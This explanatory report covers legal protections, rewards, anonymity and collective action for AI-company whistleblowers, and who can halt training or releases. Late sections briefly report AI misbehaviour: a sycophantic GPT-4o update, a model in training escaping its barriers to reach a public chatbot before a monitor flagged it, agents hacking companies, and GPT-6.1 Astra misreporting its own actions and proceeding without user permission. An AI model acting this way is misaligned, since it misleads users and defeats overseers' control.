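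The rules on proof favour the employee. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. If a judge thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway, the company would lose, though it would win under the ordinary civil standard. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 would benefit from this rule only if they first showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to defend its decision with evidence that it has so far kept private.

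A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Judges must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees into silence.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update whoever made a report every month and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. Directors therefore get warnings even if executives choose not to pass them on, although a quarterly update could arrive long after a release.

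### New York

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that removed those protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident but does not protect that person from an employer.

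The removal matters less than it seems, because New York's general law is unusually broad. New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* protects a worker who reports an activity, even a legal one, that she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and independent contractors, and protects people who object to or refuse to take part in a dangerous activity.

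A worker normally has to tell a supervisor about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is serious and imminent, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act. The hospital engineer's manager has read the results and wants to go ahead, so the engineer could probably go straight to a public body if she worked in New York.

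If her employer retaliated, she would have two years to sue. A court could give her back her job, award lost pay, and add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. But the employer has a defence if it acted for other reasons, and New York's statute doesn't require it to prove those reasons by clear and convincing evidence, as SB 53 does. The court can also make her pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact. An engineer in New York can report more kinds of danger than one in California, but may find it harder to win in court.

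### Securities law and trade secrets

Congress wrote the main federal protections for corporate whistleblowers after financial scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Anthropic's staff therefore gained this protection when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. Dodd-Frank protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and can pay them rewards.

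If the engineer's company had told investors that its tests found no serious risk, her results could be evidence that it had misled them. She could then make a protected report, but it would be about what the company told investors rather than the danger to patients, because a dangerous model isn't in itself securities fraud.

The SEC also has a rule, 21F-17, against impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. An employer can break the rule by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke the rule because they didn't exempt such reports. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have freed people only to talk to the SEC about securities law, and would not have given them a right to warn the public about AI.

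Trade secret law is a further obstacle. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Most of a frontier developer's test logs fit this description. An employee who reveals a trade secret can be sued or even criminally charged. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose one in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI).

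New York law forbids an employer to retaliate against an engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law. But if she suspects no violation, the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover those in her logs. She would be safer describing the danger and handing over the logs only if an official demands them.

California has a similar problem. Its general whistleblower law doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone who breaches trade-secret confidentiality. SB 53 has no such exception for covered employees, but it doesn't expressly give them immunity from trade-secret lawsuits. It is unclear how a court would treat a covered employee who sent model designs to the attorney general to prove a danger that broke no law.

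### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than the American statutes, including contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and former staff. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of that Act, starting on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, an employee who reports a failure to meet one of those duties may be reporting conduct that doesn't yet breach the Act.

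The AI Act's duties on makers of powerful general-purpose models came earlier. They require these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be an infringement. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. An engineer in Paris with the hospital results would therefore have a plausible infringement to report, while her colleague in San Francisco may have none.

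A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. If she shows that she reported it and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and her employer has to prove that it had other, good reasons for its actions. She can go to the authorities without telling her employer first. Contracts can't take these rights away, and she isn't liable for disclosing a trade secret if she reasonably believed that she had to disclose it to reveal the breach.

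The Directive works through national laws, which differ in detail. It probably doesn't protect someone who works in California under an American contract, even if the model she is worried about is sold in Europe.

### What the federal bill would add

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect people who report any breach of federal law connected with AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect people who report a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer wouldn't have to report a broken law or predict 50 casualties to be protected.

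The wording requires the employee to be reporting a failure to respond to a danger. Someone who called a regulator before telling anyone at the company might have a weaker claim, since the company could argue that it had not yet had a chance to respond.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to deal with the problem. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Someone who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

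A whistleblower could still lose her claim by missing a deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights a six-year period for bringing a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. She must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and she has only 90 days to do so because the bill adopts the complaint procedure of an aviation safety law.

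Double pay may also be worth less than it sounds to someone whose income is mostly shares. If an engineer lost $300,000 in salary and $1 million in shares that would have vested, she could count on $600,000 for the salary, but she might have to argue that the shares counted as "back pay". Even partial compensation affects the choice to speak. The employee in the first model faced a 60% chance of losing $2 million. If she had a 50% chance of recovering $1.5 million of that, her expected personal cost would fall from $1.2 million to $0.75 million. She would then speak if she gave strangers' losses at least about 3% of the weight of her own, instead of 5%.

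The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups sent a letter supporting it to the chairman of that committee, Bill Cassidy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers. Half of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats.

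In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

Another proposal, a package in the House of Representatives, could weaken the existing protections. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of a lawmaker who co-wrote it, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive. New York's general whistleblower law is probably safer, because it applies to all employers.

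### Four acts compared

Suppose an employee knows of a serious danger that breaks no American law, and she tells a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist, or posts about it publicly. The table shows when each law would protect her from retaliation.

| Act | California | New York | Federal law now | Federal bill, if passed | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a regulator | Only covered employees, and only about catastrophic risks | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | No general protection | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly | Yes, if the danger breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
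| Telling an outside evaluator | No | No | No | Unclear | Not usually |
| Telling a journalist | No | No | No | No | Only under certain conditions |
| Posting in public | No | No | No | No | Only under certain conditions |

The lack of clear protection for reports to outside evaluators is awkward, since companies increasingly invite these evaluators in. SB 53 protects reports to managers and other covered employees, and METR's staff are neither. Under the federal bill, a lawyer could argue that an evaluator based inside a company is "another individual working for the employer" with authority to investigate, but a court might disagree. Reports to a government evaluator, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are probably protected under SB 53 as reports to a "federal authority," since the center tests models for the Commerce Department.

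Permission from the employer also helps, because if Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR, it can hardly claim that doing so breaches their contracts. But that permission is company policy, and the company can narrow it. The researchers OpenAI fired would probably have a stronger claim under SB 53 based on their internal warnings than on their conversations with METR.

American law offers little protection to people who go to the press. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls, and in 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them. The act lists who can receive a protected report, and the list doesn't include journalists. The OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki took the same risk.

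Judges might still protect a public warning in an extreme case. They sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement, or rule against a dismissal, on grounds of public policy. LawAI points out that even lawyers find it hard to predict when judges will do this, which makes it a poor basis for a decision that could end someone's career. A person who has already resigned, like Coxon, has no job to lose, so she needs protection mainly from lawsuits and blacklisting. She has less to fear from a lawsuit if she gives only her opinion and reveals nothing confidential.

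The EU Directive protects some public disclosures. An employee can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or that they are unlikely to deal with the breach. The hospital release is three weeks away, so the engineer couldn't wait three months and would have to argue that the danger was imminent. A court might not agree that a 10% chance is enough. Some countries' press laws give additional protection to sources who talk to journalists.

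### How broad should protection be?

Supporters of broad laws argue that a list of catastrophes will always leave something out. LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that its model gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The company keeps the results secret and makes false public statements about them. LawAI was criticising an early draft of SB 53, but the enacted law has the same gap. Its list of weapons omits conventional explosives, and people rather than the model would carry out the attacks, so the danger wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements about such risks probably wouldn't apply either.

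Sayidali and colleagues make a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw it and warned the government. SB 53 would have required the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the agents might cause dozens of casualties or $1 billion of damage, and the actual harm was far smaller. They prefer the "substantial and specific danger" test, which has applied to federal civil servants for decades. Courts applying it have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

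Companies have two main objections to a law that protects every disclosure about frontier models. It would let a company learn a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff, and it could protect someone who published instructions that helped criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous capability. Both objections are more about who receives the information than about its subject. A law could let employees report any serious danger to officials in confidence without revealing anything to competitors.

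That arrangement fails if the officials can't understand the warning or won't act on it. Supporters of a wider right to speak reasonably argue that an employee then needs somewhere else to go. The EU's rule permits public disclosure after the authorities have failed to respond. This seems better than an unlimited right to publish, although the waiting period is too long for some AI releases.

The other reason is to preserve managers' freedom to dismiss people. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report first, and under SB 53 her employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Protecting reports on a broader range of subjects would make it easier to find something to report. In the laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protection led to more reports without improving detection, which gives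 this worry some support.

California's lawmakers made several concessions to critics before passing SB 53, including removing contractors from the whistleblower section, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. Removing contractors mainly preserves a company's freedom to end their contracts. It does little to protect secrets, because a contractor who tests a model has seen the same results as the employees working alongside them.

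Lawmakers can also discourage weak claims by requiring more than a sincere belief. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that there is a substantial and specific danger, while New York requires that belief to be reasonable. An engineer who sincerely misread a log that any colleague could have explained to her might therefore be protected in Illinois but not in New York. The New York standard encourages her to check her evidence before she reports it. It is also fairer than SB 53's casualty threshold, because she can check whether she has read a log correctly but can't know in advance how many people an accident will hurt.

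## Do rewards, anonymity and joint action bring more disclosures?

Whistleblower laws are meant to compensate employees for what they lose by speaking up, but most offer no reward for doing so. Some US programmes pay people for useful reports. Other schemes hide the reporter's name, or let colleagues speak up at the same time so that nobody stands out.

### What rewards do

The SEC pays people 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people who also used their company's internal channels can get a higher percentage, and people who took part in the wrongdoing or delayed unreasonably can get a lower one. The SEC reduced eight awards for delay that fiscal year, so an employee who waits for better evidence may receive a smaller award.

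In the year to September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. It paid 48 people and turned down 275. That is roughly one award for every 300 tips from everyone else, though an award can come years after the tip. The table adds figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and, for 2026, from Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site.

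| Year to September | Total awarded | People paid | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255m | 47 | $5.4m |
| 2025 | $60m | 48 | $1.3m |
| 2026 (to August) | $88m | 25 | $3.5m |

A few large awards raise these averages. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024, and without them the average that year would have been about $3.5 million.

The best evidence that money brings people forward comes from health care. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows of fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their staff can often use this law. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries.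 The gap remained when the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers, although health care may differ in other, unmeasured ways.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees had any effect. Rewards didn't spare people from retaliation either. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. Three of them won $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years.

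Rewards may also deter fraud. Leder-Luis estimates in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* that $1.9 billion in settlements from whistleblower lawsuits saved Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, nearly $19 billion. He studied successful lawsuits, so the average lawsuit probably saves less.

### An experiment with paid whistleblowers

Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that people in experiments are more likely to report wrongdoing if they are paid for it. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo ran one such experiment with 471 people at a Californian university.

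Some participants played members of the public and the rest formed firms of three. Each firm first worked on puzzles for shared pay, to build some loyalty. One member then became the manager. The other two were employees, who earned money by adding numbers, which also added money to a fund that all three would share. The manager could double the fund by solving eight of 12 harder problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six members of the public. The employees therefore also gained if the manager broke the law.

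Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and returned none of the money the public had lost through the offence. In some sessions the employee received $5 for reporting, which made it profitable. The researchers varied whether the public knew about its loss and whether it could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

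Butler and colleagues found that the payment made employees significantly more willing to report. The prospect of being judged made them more willing when the public knew about the harm, and less willing when it didn't. The public doesn't know about much of what AI staff might disclose, because outsiders can't see a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet. But the employees in the experiment knew that the offence was real and that a report would lead to a fine, and they had only a few dollars at stake.

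### False reports and moral motives

A reward could tempt people to send in false reports. Dyck and colleagues tested this and found that frivolous lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere. They counted shareholder lawsuits as frivolous if courts dismissed them or they settled for less than $3 million, so the finding is only indirect evidence about employees' tips.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. Separating false reports from true ones still takes time, and critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to do it. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in the 2025 financial year. Sorting reports would probably be harder for an AI whistleblower office, because checking a tip about a model could mean testing it.

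Money might also put off people who would have reported out of conscience. Butler and colleagues found little sign of this, but Beri and Baker say that Wallmeier's review describes the evidence as conflicting. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. When he gave them examples of penalties absent colleagues might face, offering money backfired. He concluded that people disliked being paid to harm others.

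An AI researcher would also be reporting people she knows, so Fiorin's result may apply to her better than a result from a laboratory study of strangers. Fiorin's result should matter less if she reports an unsafe model without accusing anyone. She might prefer a reward that goes to someone else. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that "prosocial" rewards, which gave the whistleblower less personal benefit, increased reporting and motivated people no less than cash.

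### How large should a reward be?

In Givati's (2016) model, as Beri and Baker describe it, the best reward is larger when the company gains more from breaking the rule and when the whistleblower loses more by reporting it. Both are likely to be high in AI. The reward has to stay below the sanction, or the whistleblower and the company could collude. If she received $12 million for reporting a violation that carried a $10 million fine, they could arrange the violation and split the extra $2 million. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the usual 10–30% of the fine unless the fines are very large.

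In the first model, the employee's expected loss from retaliation was $1.2 million. If her tip had a 10% chance of earning an award, the award would have to be $12 million to cover that loss on average. Awards are at most 30% of what the regulator collects, so it would have to collect at least $40 million from the company. If retaliation would cost her $20 million, the regulator would have to collect at least $400 million. A cautious person would want a larger award, since she would have a 90% chance of receiving nothing.

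If the company has broken no rule, there is no sanction to share with a whistleblower. The engineer who fears for the hospitals could earn an SEC award only if her company had also broken securities law, and its size would depend on the fine for that offence, not on how many patients she had saved.

Even where there is a rule, an award set as a percentage of the fine rewards early warnings poorly. An employee who speaks up before a release may prevent the violation, and then there is no fine to share. If she waits until people are hurt, the fine will probably be larger. Reducing awards for employees who delay only partly corrects this.

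A government or charity could instead pay a fixed sum for any warning that independent experts judged well founded. A LessWrong user made a similar proposal, to raise money for Daniel Kokotajlo. The experts would have to decide whether a danger that never came about had been real, and applicants would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Anonymity when few people know

The details an anonymous whistleblower discloses can still identify her. Suppose a news article mentions a test result that 40 employees could open and a remark from a meeting that 12 of them attended. If only three of those 12 had opened the result, the company has three suspects, and one of them may already have complained to a manager. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a tool that used internal Slack messages and emails to identify employees who had access to leaked information.

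The whistleblower could leave out the remark and hide among 40 people. But a tip with fewer details is harder to check and easier to dismiss. Anonymity can also weaken a later lawsuit, because the company can argue that it didn't know who made the report and so couldn't have punished her for it. Beri and Baker note that some people may go public instead because this makes retaliation easier to spot.

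OpenAI (2026), in a post about its policy on raising concerns, describes a company hotline called the Integrity Line that has taken anonymous reports at any hour since April 2024. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general, but otherwise bars them from revealing trade secrets. Compliance, legal, employee relations and security staff handle reports of possible violations, and some reports may go to the board's audit committee.

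Readers could identify an engineer on a team of six from the first paragraph of her report, even if she left out her name. She might also hesitate to report because OpenAI's security staff questioned the three researchers the company fired in October 2026. A hotline that sent safety reports straight to independent directors would partly solve this, though the directors would need to ask questions without revealing what prompted them.

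AI staff can get information to the public without giving their names, and do so fairly often. AIWI has published accounts of 22 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies, and the whistleblowers are anonymous in 16 of them. Those 16 cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and include six at OpenAI and five at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They concern matters such as cuts to safety teams, military contracts and chatbots' behaviour with children.

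The collection can't show how often anonymity fails or how many tips have no effect. AIWI picked its 22 cases from more than 70 that it found, relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their side. OpenAI may appear in many cases because it has more problems, or just because more reporters cover it. AIWI's verdicts on impact are also uncertain. For example, it lists a recall of 2 million Tesla vehicles as an outcome of Lukasz Krupski's disclosures about the company, but this doesn't show how much he contributed to the recall.

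AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders clarify a concern anonymously before deciding what to do. This may be more useful to most employees than an anonymous route to the press, because they can learn that a suspicion is wrong before it harms anyone.

### Reports that wait for a match

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed another way to protect people in *Information Escrows* (2012). An escrow is an arrangement in which a trusted third party holds something until agreed conditions are met. Ayres and Unkovic applied it to complaints such as sexual harassment, where a victim may be willing to accuse someone only if she isn't the first. For an AI company it could work like this:

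1. An employee writes a report, identifies the model and the danger, and says how many matching reports she wants before anyone reads hers.
2. The escrow agent records the date and seals the report. Her employer doesn't learn that it exists.
3. The agent compares each new report with those already held.
4. When enough of them match, the agent sends them all to the recipient the employees chose, such as the board or a regulator.
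5. If too few match, her report stays sealed, and she can withdraw it.

The escrow eases the volunteer's dilemma because each person takes a risk only if others take it too. It also makes false alarms less likely. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, requiring three of the ten people to file before anything happens would cut the chance of a harmful disclosure from 82% to about 20%.

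The same threshold can also block good reports. Suppose ten people know about a real danger and each has a 5% chance of reporting it openly. The chance that at least one does is 40%. An escrow that needs three reports will match that only if each person's chance of filing rises to about 23%, more than four times as high. If only two people knew, the escrow could never reach its threshold.

Delay is a bigger problem for reports about AI than for reports of harassment. The hospital engineer has three weeks, and her report could still be sealed when the system goes on sale. She could set a date on which the agent must release it anyway, but she might then be the only person who has reported. An employee who would otherwise have spoken out might also file a report, feel that she had done her duty, and wait.

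Reports of AI safety problems are also harder to match. Two people who accuse the same manager will both name him, but two engineers may describe the same weakness so differently that the escrow agent misses the connection. Even if their reports match, both engineers may have been misled by the same log. Giving test results to a private escrow agent could also breach a non-disclosure agreement, and SB 53 wouldn't protect the engineer for doing so. An escrow run by California's attorney general would be safer for covered employees.

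### Speaking together

Staff who already know that their colleagues agree with them can simply sign a statement. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of rival AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to control the pace of AI development as AI takes over more of the research. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

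The first-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so staff at one company could achieve little on their own. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge", according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Each signatory could see that the others were worried too, and knew that the others could see this, which makes it harder to assume that colleagues who stay silent are unconcerned.

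Signing the statement took much less courage than most disclosures. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would oppose their employer. Even with this support from company leaders, 267 people, or 24%, signed anonymously. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also observed that the wording was broad enough to attract people who disagree with one another.

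The letter did get attention. Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. IFP, a Washington think tank, cited the letter when it advised the US government to, among other things, use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI research. On 3 September three state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws also called for coordinated pacing, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They began with recent cases of AI agents hacking companies, which may have influenced them more than the letter did. Jacob Coxon signed the letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later.

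Pamela Mishkin announced a more ambitious effort, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, two days after Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. No public evidence yet shows that it has changed a company's decision. By then, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, and another letter would probably add little. A refusal to work by many employees would put more pressure on a company, because 300 researchers are much harder to dismiss than three.

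Staff at Google DeepMind in the UK voted in May 2026 to form a union, the first at a frontier AI company, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*. The article argues that AI researchers have unusual power because their employers can't replace them, and that they will lose this power as AI takes over their work.

Joint action suits worries that hundreds of people already share. It is much harder for the hospital engineer, who can't ask hundreds of colleagues for support without telling them about the weakness. A union or coalition could help her if its members agreed in advance to stop work on any release that broke the company's published safety rules. They would still need someone they trusted to look at her evidence and tell them whether the company had broken the rules.

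## Who inside an AI company can stop a training run or a release?

A union can stop work on a release only after its members agree to act. Many factories and oil companies allow a quicker halt by giving each worker stop authority, a recognised power to stop work without first getting permission. AI companies leave release decisions to a few senior people, although OpenAI now expects its on-call staff to stop training in some cases.

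### The rules on paper

At OpenAI, staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend releasing it, testing it further or adding safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive can also decide without the group, so it cannot hold up a decision by delaying its advice. The board can reverse his decision.

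The chief executive or his deputy also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms. An adviser who often opposes releases can therefore stay on only if the person she is obstructing reappoints her. The framework doesn't list the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out, so outsiders would struggle to notice if a critic lost her place.

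Other employees can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice. The engineer worried about the hospitals could use the summary to check whether the group had considered her results, but she couldn't delay the release while she waited for it.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed, and had to share their decision with the board before going ahead. Staff could report breaches anonymously. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework left approval to internal councils. Neither policy gave ordinary employees the authority to stop a release.

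AI companies commonly promise in their safety policies to stop deploying a model if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But METR noted no consensus on how much risk is acceptable. The promise therefore depends heavily on who judges the test results.

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high now has some legal force. The promise is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with California's SB 53. The framework also requires staff to document why they consider the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. An employee who saw the company ignore these rules could therefore report a violation of the law.

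The people who test AI models may not be very independent of the people who build them. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say earlier in the process. The Financial Times reported that the company had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Chen's argument is reasonable, since a late objection is harder to act on. But a tester who wants to stop a run may now have to persuade a manager who is also responsible for the research.

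### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. The company's standard tests looked good, users who tried the update in a trial liked it, and the release checks included no test for flattery.

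OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. By the 27th the problem was obvious, and on the 28th the company began restoring the previous version. This took about a day, but it couldn't undo the advice that people had already followed. In a detailed account on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" but did not name the person who had made it. Waiting would have delayed a routine update by a few days.

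The testers were overruled because they had only an impression to go on, while those in favour of launching had numbers. OpenAI later promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative.

### The September 2026 pause

OpenAI had already halted some training that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) for the latest models intended for release. Other work stayed on hold until each project met new security standards. Glaese said that people who wanted to train would have their work blocked until they met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

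On 20 September a model in training got around the new barriers and reached a public chatbot. An AI monitor sent an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

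Two and a half hours is five times OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm. That deadline applies only to the highest-priority alerts, and neither Mint nor Business Today reports how OpenAI classified this one. If it was a highest-priority alert, the responders either missed the deadline or took much longer to carry out the stop than to decide on it.

OpenAI later said the wider pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. The public heard about it on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Because the pause began before that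 disclosure, the escape is a more likely cause than bad publicity.

Neither Condon nor The Insider names the person who ordered the pause or the one who approved the restart. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it cut the models off from the internet before restarting. It could restart training but couldn't recover the 11 days, and it has since said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

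### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was not part of the training pause. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes continued tasks without asking the user for permission.

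Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* doesn't report who made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group gave advice. Altman told CNBC that such a decision was a normal part of business. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* called it a rare step for a major developer. Both descriptions could be fair, since companies often drop disappointing versions of a product but seldom announce dropping one for safety reasons.

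The decision probably set OpenAI back less than it first seemed to. The previous Astra model was less than a month old, and the company hoped to train the underlying model further and use it in later products. But users missed out on GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain said was less prone than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult.

OpenAI acted more cautiously than it had over GPT-4o, but it also had much better evidence. In 2026 the tests measured the fault, whereas in 2025 the test results had favoured release and a few people had felt uneasy. An employee therefore can't infer from the Astra decision whether OpenAI would now hold back a model because an experienced tester had a bad feeling about it.

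### Pulling the cord

At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a problem pulls a cord that calls a team leader. The line stops only if the leader hasn't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the worker's section. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky reported that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

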